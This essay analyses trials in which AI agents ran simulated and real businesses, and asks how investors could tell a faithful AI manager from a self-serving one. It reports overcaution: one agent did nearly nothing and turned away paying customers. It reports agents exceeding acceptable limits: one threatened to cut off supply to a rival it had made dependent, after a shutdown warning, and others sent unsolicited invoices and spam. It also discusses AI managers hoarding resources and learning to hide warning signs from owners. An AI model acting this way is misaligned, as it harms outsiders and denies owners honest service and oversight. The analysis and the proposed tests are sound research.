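In CEO-Bench, the simulation that Chen and colleagues built, the agent runs a fictional software company that starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and negotiates with large clients. It sees only what a real manager could see, such as sales records and complaints on social media. The company closes early if its cash falls below zero.

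Sixteen models each ran the company three times, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished their best run with more than the starting $1 million: Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. Chen and colleagues also tested a set of fixed rules that used no language model, which reached $15.8 million after they had tried many settings for it. They estimate very roughly that a manager could have made at most $2.2 billion, so even the best agents missed nearly all the profitable growth available.

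Spending little didn't protect an agent from losses. Claude Opus 4.7 settled early into cutting costs, waiting and guarding its cash. An investor reading its memos might have thought it was hoarding cash, but its best run ended with $70,620, about 7% of what it started with.

Opus 4.8 is a better candidate because it built a large customer base, became more passive once it had a cash reserve, and had no customers left by the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol also lost all its customers, by day 420. Agents are scored only on closing cash, so they have reason to run the business down near the last day, but little reason to do so with half the run left. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the final week and finished with five times as much cash as Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's early retreat was probably a mistake even when judged only by closing cash.

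Fable 5 did respond to the end date. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its closing cash, in which weekly operating spending fell from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. An agent scored on closing cash should neglect the future in this way, and Fable 5 needed no motive of its own to plan it.

These habits may come partly from the software the models run in. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol inside commercial coding tools instead of their own simple set-up, the models took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, were responsible. If so, an AI manager may sit idle because of the software around it.

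### Vending machines and a dependent rival

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business. The agent gets $500, one machine in San Francisco and a year to make money. It looks online for suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, haggles by email and handles refund requests. According to its prompt, only its final bank balance matters. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

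Any competent agent, faithful or self-serving, would end the year with a lot of cash, because it has nobody to pay and its one machine can hold only so much stock. Those balances are about equally likely in either case, so they aren't evidence of hoarding.

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Anthropic reported that an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview turned a rival into a customer that depended on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply. The prompt had warned that weaker agents would be shut down.

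This episode looks more like a firm extending its control than any other in these trials. Resource dependence theory mostly concerns firms trying to escape dependence on others, whereas this agent made a rival dependent on it and used that dependence. The agent's pursuit of a high score could still explain the threat by itself, because a supplier that can stop deliveries can put pressure on its rival's prices, and less price competition means a larger balance. The shutdown warning is another possible reason, and Andon Labs could test how much it mattered by running the same competition without it.

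In the Harvard study led by Eugene Soltes, cost pressure produced a different kind of misconduct. Vending agents that had to pay for each use of the model came to dismiss most refund requests. Both reading the requests and granting refunds cost money, so this behaviour also follows from the pursuit of profit. But the agents saved money by using the model less, whereas a manager that valued its own computing power beyond what the business needed would have cut other spending. The study is therefore weak evidence against that form of instrumental accumulation.

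Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. According to technews, the first agent at Anthropic's office gave goods away and turned down good deals, so it had too little money left for its owners to collect. By the end of 2025, leading models could run such a machine at a profit. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an office vending machine is a simple business with regular customers.

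### Fifteen new firms that all lost money

Starting a firm is harder. In Andon Labs' *Make me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three leading models each started five real businesses and competed to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and the ability to start more agents. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours. After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

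| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per firm | Average spending per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $342 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $282 |

The last column shows each model's spending, calculated as its losses plus its revenue. Even the model that spent the most used only about a third of its capital on average. A manager scored on revenue would have had reason to spend all of it.

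Astra won by doing the least. It spent $65 per firm on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service on a firm's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Andon Labs says Astra did so little because it calculated that "doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026) adds in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

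The calculation was right, since a firm that closed on the first morning would have beaten all fifteen. But an agent that assumes failure without testing demand will also pass up good businesses, leaving its owner with an idle account instead of the firm they paid for. The agent may have been protecting the money left in Astra's accounts for the owner, or keeping it from them. We can't tell from the trial which it was, because nobody asked for the money back.

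Fable 5.2 came closest to expanding at a loss. One of its firms, which printed same-day funeral programmes, made two sales worth $338 and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. All twelve sales in the trial came through Google advertisements, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% typically for businesses run by people. Few new firms recover their advertising costs within 77 hours, and an owner can learn from advertisements that fail, so the same spending would be much more worrying in the sixth month.

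### When the instruction is to grow

Bottleneck Labs has run two similar trials. In the first, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol control of an iPhone app called GutCheck for 24 hours, with $350 to spend. It told the model to "grow this business as much as possible, now".

The agent began by checking the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It then looked for places to advertise, but failed logins and bot detection blocked it almost everywhere. With time running out, it paid a testing service $99.50 for a 50-tester campaign to raise the number of users, and arranged for the testers to be rewarded if they bought the app. It also changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The number of users rose from 61 to 66, and the app earned no new revenue.

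If the campaign brought in all five new users, each cost about $20 and would pay nothing for the app. This was the clearest case in these trials of an agent growing a business at its owners' expense. But the owners had asked for growth and hadn't mentioned profit, so the agent was pursuing the goal they had set, as an executive with a revenue bonus might.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the second trial, in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours, this time with instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. After an email service blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, Qwen sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for reviews of their software that they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. Grok collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from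 an online forum and bombarded them with offers to rewrite their CVs.

The agents were trying to take money from outsiders. Their owners would have received it if the attempts had worked and complaints had not undone them, so none of this was empire-building.

Apart from such bursts of activity, almost all of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one, Muse, slept for over 40 hours in a row. Together they spent only about $360 of their $2,100. However, they also used about $2,800 of computing, which didn't come out of their accounts. That averages $400 per agent, more than the $300 each had been given to invest, so their bank balances made them look cheaper to their owners than they were. MMM-Bench also left computing costs out of its profit figures.

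GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both trials. When its goal was money instead of growth, it offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours. This suggests that the instruction affects the model's behavior, but the trials are not closely comparable because it inherited an app in the first and started from nothing in the second.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, with human staff and an AI manager called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona had a $21,000 budget and could hire people and order stock. According to Futurism, the café soon had $5,700 in sales but had spent over $16,000 of its budget. Mona had ordered thousands of rubber gloves for a handful of staff.

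Andon attributes the storeroom full of unneeded goods to Mona forgetting its earlier orders. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so an old order can drop out of view, and the model then orders the same thing again. An investor might otherwise blame such waste on a manager who likes running something big. The first few weeks also exaggerate how much Mona overspent, because they include the one-time costs of opening a café.

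Andon later replaced Gemini with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, which puts the loss under Gemini at $6,000. The café still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café took in. The business itself probably contributed to the losses, since they continued under a second model, and technews mentions the high rent and the wages of the human staff.

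Andon runs the café as an experiment and learns from it whether or not it makes money, so it has a reason to keep the café open when a human owner might have closed it by now. An outsider could mistake this for a manager refusing to give up a failing business. Many AI-run firms are also experiments at the moment, so their poor returns are weak evidence about their managers.

### What groups of agents did differently

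Larger AI-run firms will probably divide the work among many agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared groups of agents with single agents that used the same model, on twelve tasks where a business goal conflicted with ethics. In ten of the tasks, each based on conduct that an American regulator had penalised, the agents wrote advice for a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, they wrote software.

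With Claude Opus 4.1, groups of agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. When Shen and colleagues left out refusals, the ethics gap narrowed from 2.9 points to 2.3 on a seven-point scale, so single agents' more frequent refusals explain only some of it. Human raters who didn't know who had written each proposal also found the groups' work less ethical.

One cause was the division of labour. An agent working on financial projections or web searches saw only its own part of the problem and did not consider the ethics of the whole, whereas an agent working alone had to consider everything. One software task was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, and false stories attracted more. Most single agents added fixed safeguards against misinformation, but the groups almost always left them out.

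Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but colleagues ignored them and then dropped them from later emails. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

None of the groups had to decide whether to keep its owners' money. But a general condition, such as preferring dividends to poor investments, could be lost when a manager divides up the work. Suppose a chief executive agent asks one agent to find companies to buy and another to estimate the savings. Neither has a reason to mention that the owners might prefer the cash, and other agents might stop emailing a finance agent that did. The firm could then make a bad acquisition that no single agent would have proposed.

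The effect depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consulting tasks. It almost vanished in a task about treating hospital patients but stayed the same in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two GPT models, one of which, GPT-4.1, scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

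### Incompetence, obedience or accumulation

Each episode has three possible explanations. The agent may be incompetent and do something that lowers its own score. It may be obedient and raise its score at someone else's expense. Or it may be accumulating more resources than its score rewards, giving up part of that score to keep them under its control.

| Episode | Likeliest explanation | Reason for doubt |
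|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 loses all its customers by mid-run | Incompetence | A cash score gives customers no value at the end |
| Fable 5 plans to cut spending in the final weeks | Obedience | The forecast may have had other purposes |
| Mythos Preview threatens a dependent rival | Obedience | The warning about shutdown may have mattered |
| GPT-6.2 Astra leaves its capital unspent | Obedience | It gave up before testing demand |
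| GPT-5.6 Sol pays for new users | Obedience | The owners presumably wanted real customers |
| Mona buys thousands of gloves | Incompetence | Andon's explanation is hard to check from outside |

None of these episodes requires the third explanation, but the trials would have had trouble detecting it. Suppose an agent values each dollar it controls at λ dollars on top of its score. If the score is closing cash K, the agent maximises

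K + λK = (1 + λ)K

The same plan gives the highest K whether λ is 0 or 10, so an agent that craves cash makes exactly the same choices as one that only follows its instructions. A score based on profit also fails to distinguish the two when the agent can't pay anything out, because each dollar of profit then adds a dollar to the firm's cash. If the score were P, the present value of payouts to the owners, the agent would maximise P + λK. Keeping a dollar that the owners should have had would then lower its score, and an observer could see it accept that loss.

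Most of the agents also never had the free cash flow that Jensen says managers waste. The new firms in MMM-Bench and the Bottleneck Labs trials made no profit, and more than half of the companies in CEO-Bench went bankrupt. Researchers may not be able to tell whether an AI manager would build an empire until it can run a business well.

### What the trials leave out

The owners did not ask for their money back in any of these trials. Such a request would distinguish a faithful manager, who would simply return the money, from one who wants to keep resources and would have to refuse, delay or spend the money first.

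The agents also had little reason to plan far ahead. The real firms in MMM-Bench and the Bottleneck Labs trials ran for a few days at most, and the simulations had a known final date. A manager that gathers resources for later use should gather more when it expects to remain in charge for years. The café and the vending machines have run longer, but the café has no surplus and a vending machine offers few ways to spend one.

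No agent had a realistic chance to buy another company. Much of the evidence about empire-building by human managers comes from acquisitions, including Mobil's purchase of a retailer and the small deals made by executives with growth bonuses, so these trials had no equivalent of the best-studied kind of human empire-building.

Finally, no agent had to choose between paying its owners and adding to its own capacity. CEO-Bench lets the agent buy computing for the company's customers but not for itself. Soltes's agents paid for the computing they used to think, but had no owners expecting a dividend.

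### A trial that could tell them apart

A better trial would start with a simulated company that already makes steady profits and has few good projects left, like Jensen's broadcaster with a scarce licence. The agent wouldn't need to find customers, so poor salesmanship couldn't hide its other habits. The researchers would tell it to maximise the present value of payouts, discounted at the 10% that the owners could earn elsewhere at the same risk. The simulation would have a 1% chance of ending each month, so it would have no fixed final date and would last a little over eight years on average. At the end, the researchers would credit the owners with a fair value for whatever was left, so the agent would gain nothing by stripping the firm.

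Each month the agent would see several one-year projects with returns between 0% and 20%. Some would be new equipment and others would be companies for sale, in related and unrelated industries. A faithful manager would accept those that return more than 10% and pay out the rest of the cash. If i* is the lowest return that the agent accepts and r is what the owners can earn elsewhere, its private benefit per dollar invested, or its equivalent, is

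b = 1 − (1 + i*)/(1 + r)

An agent that accepts anything above 7% has a b of about 0.027. In the earlier investment example, it would invest $214 million instead of $200 million and cost the owners about $190,000.

An agent might also accept a project that returns 7% because it expects 12%. The researchers should ask for a forecast before each decision, as Chen and colleagues already have their agents forecast the company's cash four weeks ahead. If the agent expects 7% and still accepts the project, overconfidence isn't the reason.

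The owners would ask for all the surplus cash at random times. In half the runs, the agent would learn of the request a month early. The researchers would record how much it paid, how long it took and whether it described the surplus accurately. They would also compare its spending in the month before the request in runs with and without a warning. A burst of new projects that returned less than 10% after a warning would suggest that the agent was trying to keep the money from the owners.

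To test whether the agent values its own capacity, the researchers could offer it two investments with the same price and the same 7% return. One would be extra computing power and memory for the agent, and the other a delivery van. A faithful manager would reject both. An agent that often bought the computing power but rarely the van would be valuing the computing power for more than its return. For a fair comparison, the simulation would have to ensure that the computing power added no more to the firm's earnings than the van did.

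Running the same model with different scores would show whether it hoards cash only because it is scored on cash. An agent that hoards when scored on closing cash, but pays out when scored on payouts, is following instructions. One that hoards in both cases might have picked up the habit in training, or might want the money for some further goal. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could tell the agent that a different model with different goals will take over next month. An agent saving for its own goal would have less reason to continue, while one saving out of habit probably wouldn't change. This test works only if the agent believes what it is told.

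If a faithful agent accepts 10% of bad projects by mistake and a self-serving one accepts 20%, researchers would need about 200 bad offers for each kind of agent, a manageable number, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Decisions within one run affect one another, so 200 offers in a single company would provide less evidence than 200 independent ones. Researchers would do better to copy one company many times and change a single detail in each copy. According to ZenML, Andon Labs already does something similar. It makes "digital clones" of its real businesses and continues them as simulations, because models can often tell when a business is invented and nobody can rerun a real one.

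An AI manager can still recognize a clone, for instance if its customers never behave oddly, so the test should include a few real firms. Testing those can begin before the rest of the design is ready. The owner of a profitable vending machine could ask its AI manager to hand over three months' profits, then compare what the manager bought in the weeks before and after the request.

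## The warning signs judged one by one

Until someone runs such a trial, investors have to judge AI-run firms by outward signs, most of which they learned from firms run by people. This section judges each sign by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears under a self-serving manager than under a faithful one.

"Self-serving" has a wider meaning here for an AI than for a person. It covers any AI manager that puts the firm's size, or its own control of resources, ahead of the owners' interest, whether because of its score, a habit from training or a further goal. An AI that obediently raises a badly chosen score therefore counts as self-serving, although the label is a little unfair, because the owners lose the same money.

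### How much a sign should change an investor's mind

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, is

odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

Suppose 10% of managers are self-serving, so the odds that a given manager is self-serving start at 1 to 9. The percentages in these examples are invented.

The first warning sign is a lavish head office. If 40% of self-serving human managers have one and 10% of faithful ones do, the likelihood ratio is 4. Seeing such an office then raises the odds that a manager is self-serving from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. Neither kind of AI manager enjoys a lavish office. If 5% of the firms under each kind have one because a founder wanted it, the ratio is 1, and the probability that the AI is self-serving stays at 10%.

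Surplus cash is less clear-cut. Suppose 50% of self-serving human managers hold it and 20% of faithful ones do, whereas in AI-run firms the figures are 80% and 60%. It helps to count firms:

| Out of 1,000 firms | Run by people | Run by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving managers with surplus cash | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Faithful managers with surplus cash | 180 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Chance that a manager with surplus cash is self-serving | 50/230 = 22% | 80/620 = 13% |

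A larger share of self-serving managers hoard cash in AI-run firms than in human-run firms, but a hoard is weaker evidence of self-serving management there because so many faithful managers hold one too. Hoards may already have become weaker evidence in human-run firms during the long rise in cash holdings that Bates and colleagues linked to precaution.

A low cash balance, however, is slightly more reassuring in the AI-run firms. It lowers the probability from 10% to 5.3% there, compared with 6.5% in the human-run ones.

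Investors who see several signs can safely multiply the ratios only if, for a given kind of manager, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. Low payouts and large cash holdings don't meet this condition, because a dollar that the firm doesn't pay out often stays in its bank account, so the two signs partly count the same dollar twice. If low payouts also had a ratio of 2.5 in human firms, multiplying the ratios would raise the probability to 41%, which would be too high.

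### The verdicts

A sign disappears if its cause existed only in human managers. It weakens if faithful AI managers show it nearly as often as self-serving ones, and it holds if faithful ones rarely show it. Some signs need translation because the fact they relied on no longer exists, but something in an AI-run firm has the same role.

| Warning sign | What can cause it | Verdict for an AI-run firm |
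|---|---|---|
| Size-linked pay | Contracts that reward growth | Needs translation |
| Perks | Personal enjoyment, or real business use | Disappears |
| Executive age and tenure | Years of pay still at stake; knowledge and contacts gained in the job | Age disappears, tenure needs translation |
| Trophy acquisitions | Prestige, overconfidence, imitation of famous executives | Weakens |
| Diversification | Protecting the job, enjoying size, escaping dependence, cheap coordination | Weakens |
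| Surplus cash | Precaution, a cash score, saving for a further goal | Weakens |
| Refused payouts | A cash score, saving for a further goal, occasionally a real need | Holds |
| Reinvestment at poor returns | Nearly every motive, and bad forecasts | Holds |
| Assets only this manager can run | Entrenchment, or efficient specialisation | Needs translation |
| Takeover defences | Entrenchment, or reassurance for business partners | Needs translation |
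| Vague disclosure | Hiding waste from owners, or profits from competitors | Holds |

These verdicts rest on reasoning about causes. There are still too few AI-run firms for anyone to measure the ratios by counting.

### Signs that describe a human manager

Pay, perks and age hold up worst as warning signs in AI-run firms, because they all describe the manager as a person. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) raises a similar worry about the law, arguing that fiduciary duties, pay incentives, oversight and disclosure rules all presume an agent with motives that someone can influence or punish, whereas AI creates an agency problem that comes from misalignment, not greed. That argument is good for pay but less convincing for oversight and disclosure, because a spending limit or an audited account can constrain a manager that has no motives.

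Size-linked pay is the easiest warning sign to adapt to AI-run firms. An investor should ask what the AI is scored on and whether any person or supplier earns more when the firm grows. The owner can read the AI's instructions, so the written part of the answer is easier to get than a human manager's real preferences. Whatever the AI picked up in training is much harder to find out.

Even in human firms, perks may deserve less suspicion than the invented figures of 40% and 10% imply. Rajan and Wulf, in *Are Perks Purely Managerial Excess?*, reasoned that if perks mostly served to take owners' money, they should be most common at firms with high free cash flow and few investment prospects, and less common at closely monitored firms. They judged the evidence "at best, mixed" and found that firms offer perks where they make managers more productive. Some perks are still hard to defend. Aggarwal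 and Samwick mention the managers of RJR Nabisco, a tobacco and food company, who spent shareholders' money on jet rides for dogs. Similar spending at an AI-run firm would raise the question of which person it benefited.

An AI has no retirement date, so its age is of no use to an investor as a warning sign. The time left before the owner intends to change the system or its goal replaces age, and the owner usually decides when that happens. Tenure still matters, because a system that has run a firm for years may have built up records and routines that others can't use.

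### Signs in how the firm uses its money

A trophy acquisition is a purchase that appeals to the buyer mainly because the target is famous or glamorous. An AI has no vanity to satisfy, which removes one cause of these purchases. Overconfidence and imitation remain, and an AI scored on revenue will find any large target attractive, famous or not. An investor who sees an AI-run firm overpay for a football club should look first at the human founder, then at the forecast behind the price.

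Diversification is a weaker warning sign in AI-run firms for a different reason. A self-serving AI has less reason to diversify than a self-serving human manager, because it has no job to protect. A faithful AI has more reason to diversify than a faithful human manager, because it may be able to run unrelated businesses cheaply. Owners can still check whether each new business earns more inside the firm than it did outside.

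Surplus cash is a doubtful warning sign even in firms run by people. In *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008) found that American firms with weaker governance, judged by their takeover defences and inside ownership, held less cash than better-governed firms. Firms with both weak shareholder rights and excess cash increased their capital spending and acquisitions, and were less profitable. Harford and colleagues concluded that weakly controlled managers spend cash quickly rather than hoard it.

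If that is right, the 50% in the cash example is too high, and in some human firms large cash holdings might even count slightly in the manager's favour. But the study compares firms by their governance, not by the kind of manager they have, and a well-controlled firm may still have a self-serving manager who lacks the freedom to spend. The result also may not carry over to AI. An AI manager gathering resources for a further goal should prefer cash to a specialised factory, so it may keep cash that a human empire-builder would have spent.

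Refusing to pay money out is stronger evidence of empire-building than merely holding it. Many faithful managers pay low dividends, but few would refuse an owner who asks for money the firm doesn't need. Keeping money is also more revealing than usual after a windfall that brings no new opportunities, like the lawsuit awards that Blanchard and colleagues studied, because a faithful manager then has few reasons to keep it. An investor in an AI-run firm can look for similar windfalls, such as a tax refund or the proceeds from selling a division.

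There are still honest reasons to hold on to a windfall. Blanchard and colleagues point out that closing plants is expensive, partly because of severance pay, so a struggling firm may need cash to shrink. If a manager gives that reason, closures should follow soon.

Reinvestment at poor returns holds best in AI-run firms of all the signs in the accounts, because it comes close to measuring the owners' loss directly, whether the manager wanted prestige, a higher score or more resources. It is also rare enough among faithful managers to be a useful sign. Aggarwal and Samwick cite a survey by Poterba and Summers in which firms demanded returns above their cost of capital before they would invest, which suggests that many firms turn down good projects. They also cite Kaplan's study of 76 management buyouts, after which profitability rose and capital spending fell, as one would expect if some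 of the earlier spending had been wasteful and the managers cut it once they owned more of the firm.

The main difficulty is measuring the right return. Suppose a firm has $100 million in old assets that earn 20% and invests $20 million in new ones that earn 4%. Its overall return is

(20 + 0.8)/120 ≈ 17.3%

which looks excellent, although the owners could have earned 10% elsewhere on the new money. They need the return on recent investment, separately from everything else. They also need several years of it, or many small projects, since a poor result may just be bad luck. And because a manager who forecasts badly earns poor returns too, this sign is better at showing that owners should stop the spending than at showing why it happened.

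### Signs that the manager is hard to replace

The assets that make an AI manager costly to replace will probably be data and software rather than railroad track, so investors who look only for assets like track would miss them.

A common takeover defence is a staggered board, where only some directors face election each year. *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses* (Johnson, Karpoff and Yi, 2021) reports that one additional defence was associated with an average increase of $23.0 million in a firm's value when it first sold shares to the public. Among firms that survived for ten years, it was associated with a decrease of $41.5 million. The relationship turned negative after about four or five years.

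Takeover defences may benefit young firms by reassuring their business partners. A large customer may hesitate to depend on a young supplier if a new owner could buy it and change its strategy. Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2015), in *The bonding hypothesis of takeover defenses*, found that firms going public adopted more defences when they had important business relationships to protect. As firms age, these benefits shrink and protecting managers does more harm.

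Yet firms hardly ever remove their defences. In a given year, a firm with defences had a 98.7% chance of keeping all of them, and 93.3% of the firms in the 2021 study never removed one after going public. A defence at a twelve-year-old firm therefore mostly reflects what someone decided twelve years ago, when the present manager may not have worked there. An investor would learn more about the present manager from how he or she responds to a shareholder who proposes removing it.

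Most AI-run businesses so far are small and privately owned, so the owner can replace the AI without a takeover. The equivalent question is who can cancel the AI's access to the firm's accounts, how quickly, and at what cost. The innocent explanation also applies, since customers who have connected their ordering systems to an AI manager may want a promise that a new owner won't switch it off right after buying the firm.

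### Vague disclosure

The evidence on vague disclosure comes from a change in American accounting rules. SFAS 131, issued in 1997, let most multinationals stop reporting profits by region. They still had to report sales by region and total foreign profit, so an investor could see that a firm was selling more in Mexico but not whether it was making money there.

Hope and Thomas (2007), in *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure*, followed 502 multinationals for up to five years before and after the change. About 74% stopped disclosing regional profits.

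| | Stopped disclosing | Kept disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in foreign sales over five years | 29.2% | 13.9% |
| Foreign profit margin in the first year | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Foreign profit margin four years later | 6.4% | 9.1% |
| Market value relative to book assets, before | 2.05 | 2.15 |
| Market value relative to book assets, after | 1.57 | 1.87 |

The firms that stopped disclosing grew faster abroad and earned lower margins there. Fast growth alone doesn't explain the lower margins, since firms with above-median foreign growth generally had higher margins than the rest. The faster growth appeared only in the foreign results the firms had stopped reporting, and only after the rule changed.

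Managers chose whether to disclose, so some may have stopped disclosing because they already expected poor results. Hope and Thomas looked for this in earlier share returns, analysts' forecasts and managers' own forecasts, and found no sign of it. Those checks can't rule out that a manager kept a plan for foreign expansion private. But it hardly matters to an investor whether secrecy allowed the waste or a wasteful plan led to the secrecy, since the two went together either way.

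The usual innocent explanation, that firms hide profits from competitors, fits these firms poorly. A firm has most reason to hide profits when they are high, and accounting for concerns about competitors did not change the results.

The 74% limits what an investor can infer about any one firm. Out of 100 firms, 74 stopped disclosing. If 10 of the 100 managers are self-serving, then even if all 10 were among those who stopped, the chance that a particular non-discloser is self-serving would be only 10/74, or 13.5%. In general,

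probability after seeing the sign ≤ probability before ÷ share of all firms that show the sign

so a very common sign can't raise suspicion much, however well it predicts results on average.

In AI-run firms, failure to report regional profits could become a rarer but stronger warning sign. Members of the boards that wrote SFAS 131 told Hope and Thomas that they dropped the requirement to report these profits as a concession to companies that found the other new requirements too burdensome. An AI manager that already tracks every sale can produce regional accounts with almost no effort, so it would not have that excuse. Owners should judge the figures, not the commentary, because the AI can produce fifty pages of commentary just as easily.

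In firms where a person is still in charge but takes advice from AI, a poorly informed board may become weaker evidence of a self-serving executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who can consult an AI privately. This executive needs less advice from the board and so has less reason to share information with it. If the model is right, even well-meaning executives would tell their boards less.

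### New signs for AI managers

Four signs seem worth watching for in AI-run firms, though they are only proposals and nobody knows their likelihood ratios. Arbel and colleagues give a reason to expect low ratios. If an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goal, faithful AI managers will gather them too. They also warn that two copies of an AI may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one. So each sign has to concern resources that the business has no evident use for.

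Computing power beyond the workload is the easiest warning sign to measure. Suppose a shop needs 40 processors on an ordinary day and 90 in its busiest week. Paying for 100 all year may be sensible, but paying for 300 needs an explanation, which could include a bulk discount, tests of a new product or a supplier known for running out. The owner can ask the manager to give up the unused capacity. If the firm could rent it again within minutes at the same price, a faithful manager would lose nothing by agreeing.

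A second sign is accounts and permissions unrelated to the task, such as a licence to trade shares held by a florist's AI. In the companies that Arbel and colleagues propose, the AI in charge would issue the AIs below it digital tokens, each limited in time, scope or amount. One token might let an AI inspect network settings without changing them, and another might let it spend up to $100. Every action would carry a signature that investigators could trace. Arbel and colleagues designed this system to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong, but an owner could also use it to list every permission an AI holds and find those it never uses. Kolt (2026), who applies agency law to AI agents, also argues that governing them will take new technical and legal infrastructure, partly to make them visible.

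Unused permissions often exist simply because software tends to request broad access by default and people rarely withdraw access once they have granted it. As with takeover defences, a new request for unrelated access is more informative than an old permission that nobody cancelled.

Another possible warning sign is an AI manager that makes its partners dependent on it, as one agent did to a rival in a simulated vending business. But customers also come to depend on a supplier because its product is good. The terms of the relationship may help separate the two cases. A manager seeking lasting customers has reason to reassure them, for example with a long contract at a fixed price, while one seeking power over them has reason to stay free to cut them off. This test is far from conclusive, because a manager that uses such power may be serving the firm's owners at everyone else's expense.

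The last sign is spending that makes the manager costly to replace. Custom software and specialised records can also make a business more efficient, so they are weak evidence on their own. The owner could measure the cost of replacement directly by having a different model run a copy of the business for a week, using only the firm's records. Some difficulty is normal. If the cost doubles from one year to the next while the business stays the same, as it did in the railroad example, the owner should ask what the spending was for.

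### When the manager knows the list

An AI manager probably knows most of these signs already, because language models are trained on text that includes economics papers on empire-building. Few human executives read those papers, though they have access to them.

A self-serving manager who knows the list of warning signs may avoid a sign while keeping the aim behind it. Suppose 40% of self-serving human managers have a lavish head office, compared with 10% of faithful ones, a ratio of 4. If the share among self-serving managers fell to 10%, the ratio would drop to 1 and the sign would no longer help tell the two groups apart. If that share fell to 5%, a lavish office would count in the manager's favour, because faithful managers would be twice as likely to have one.

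A loyal manager that knows investors distrust large cash holdings may also react, keeping too little cash to get through a downturn just to look loyal. The firm would then be more vulnerable, and its cash holdings would no longer help the owners judge whether its manager is loyal.

Aggarwal and Samwick note that managers can easily manipulate reported investment, and give this as one reason executives' contracts depend on share prices instead. Training creates a version of this problem that is specific to AI. If a developer penalises a model whenever it shows a warning sign, the model may learn to serve the owners, or it may only learn not to show the sign, and the two would look the same from outside. Developers who want a sign to stay useful should keep it out of training and use it only to check the finished system.

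### Signs that are costly to avoid

A self-serving manager can avoid some warning signs without giving up much that it wants, for example by doing without a lavish office or writing a frank-sounding letter to shareholders. It can avoid others only by behaving, at least for the moment, as a faithful manager would. The best example is failing to return cash when the owners request it. To avoid this sign, the manager has to hand over money it would like to keep, and the owners can confirm this by checking their own bank account.

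Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of self-serving managers would refuse or delay a request for the firm's whole surplus, and that 5% of faithful managers would do the same because they expect a large bill. The likelihood ratio is 12. A refusal or delay would raise the probability that the manager is self-serving from 10% to 57%, and prompt payment would lower it to 4.5%.

The size of the request matters. Imagine a manager that controls a surplus S, wants to keep as much of it as possible, and believes that a refusal would lead the owners to remove it with probability p. If it hands over an amount D, it keeps S − D. If it refuses, it keeps all of S with probability 1 − p and otherwise nothing. It therefore does better by paying whenever

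D < p × S

If a disloyal manager had a $10 million surplus and a 50% chance of being removed for refusing to pay, it would pay any amount up to $5 million and resist a request for more. A small dividend paid on time is weak evidence of loyalty, because loyal and disloyal managers would both pay it. A disloyal manager that expects to control the firm's future profits would lose even more if removed, so it might hand over the whole surplus this year to keep its position.

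Asking the manager to pay out cash protects the owners even when it fails to reveal what kind of manager they have, because they still get the money. A warning sign that is easy to avoid is useless once the manager has learned to avoid it.

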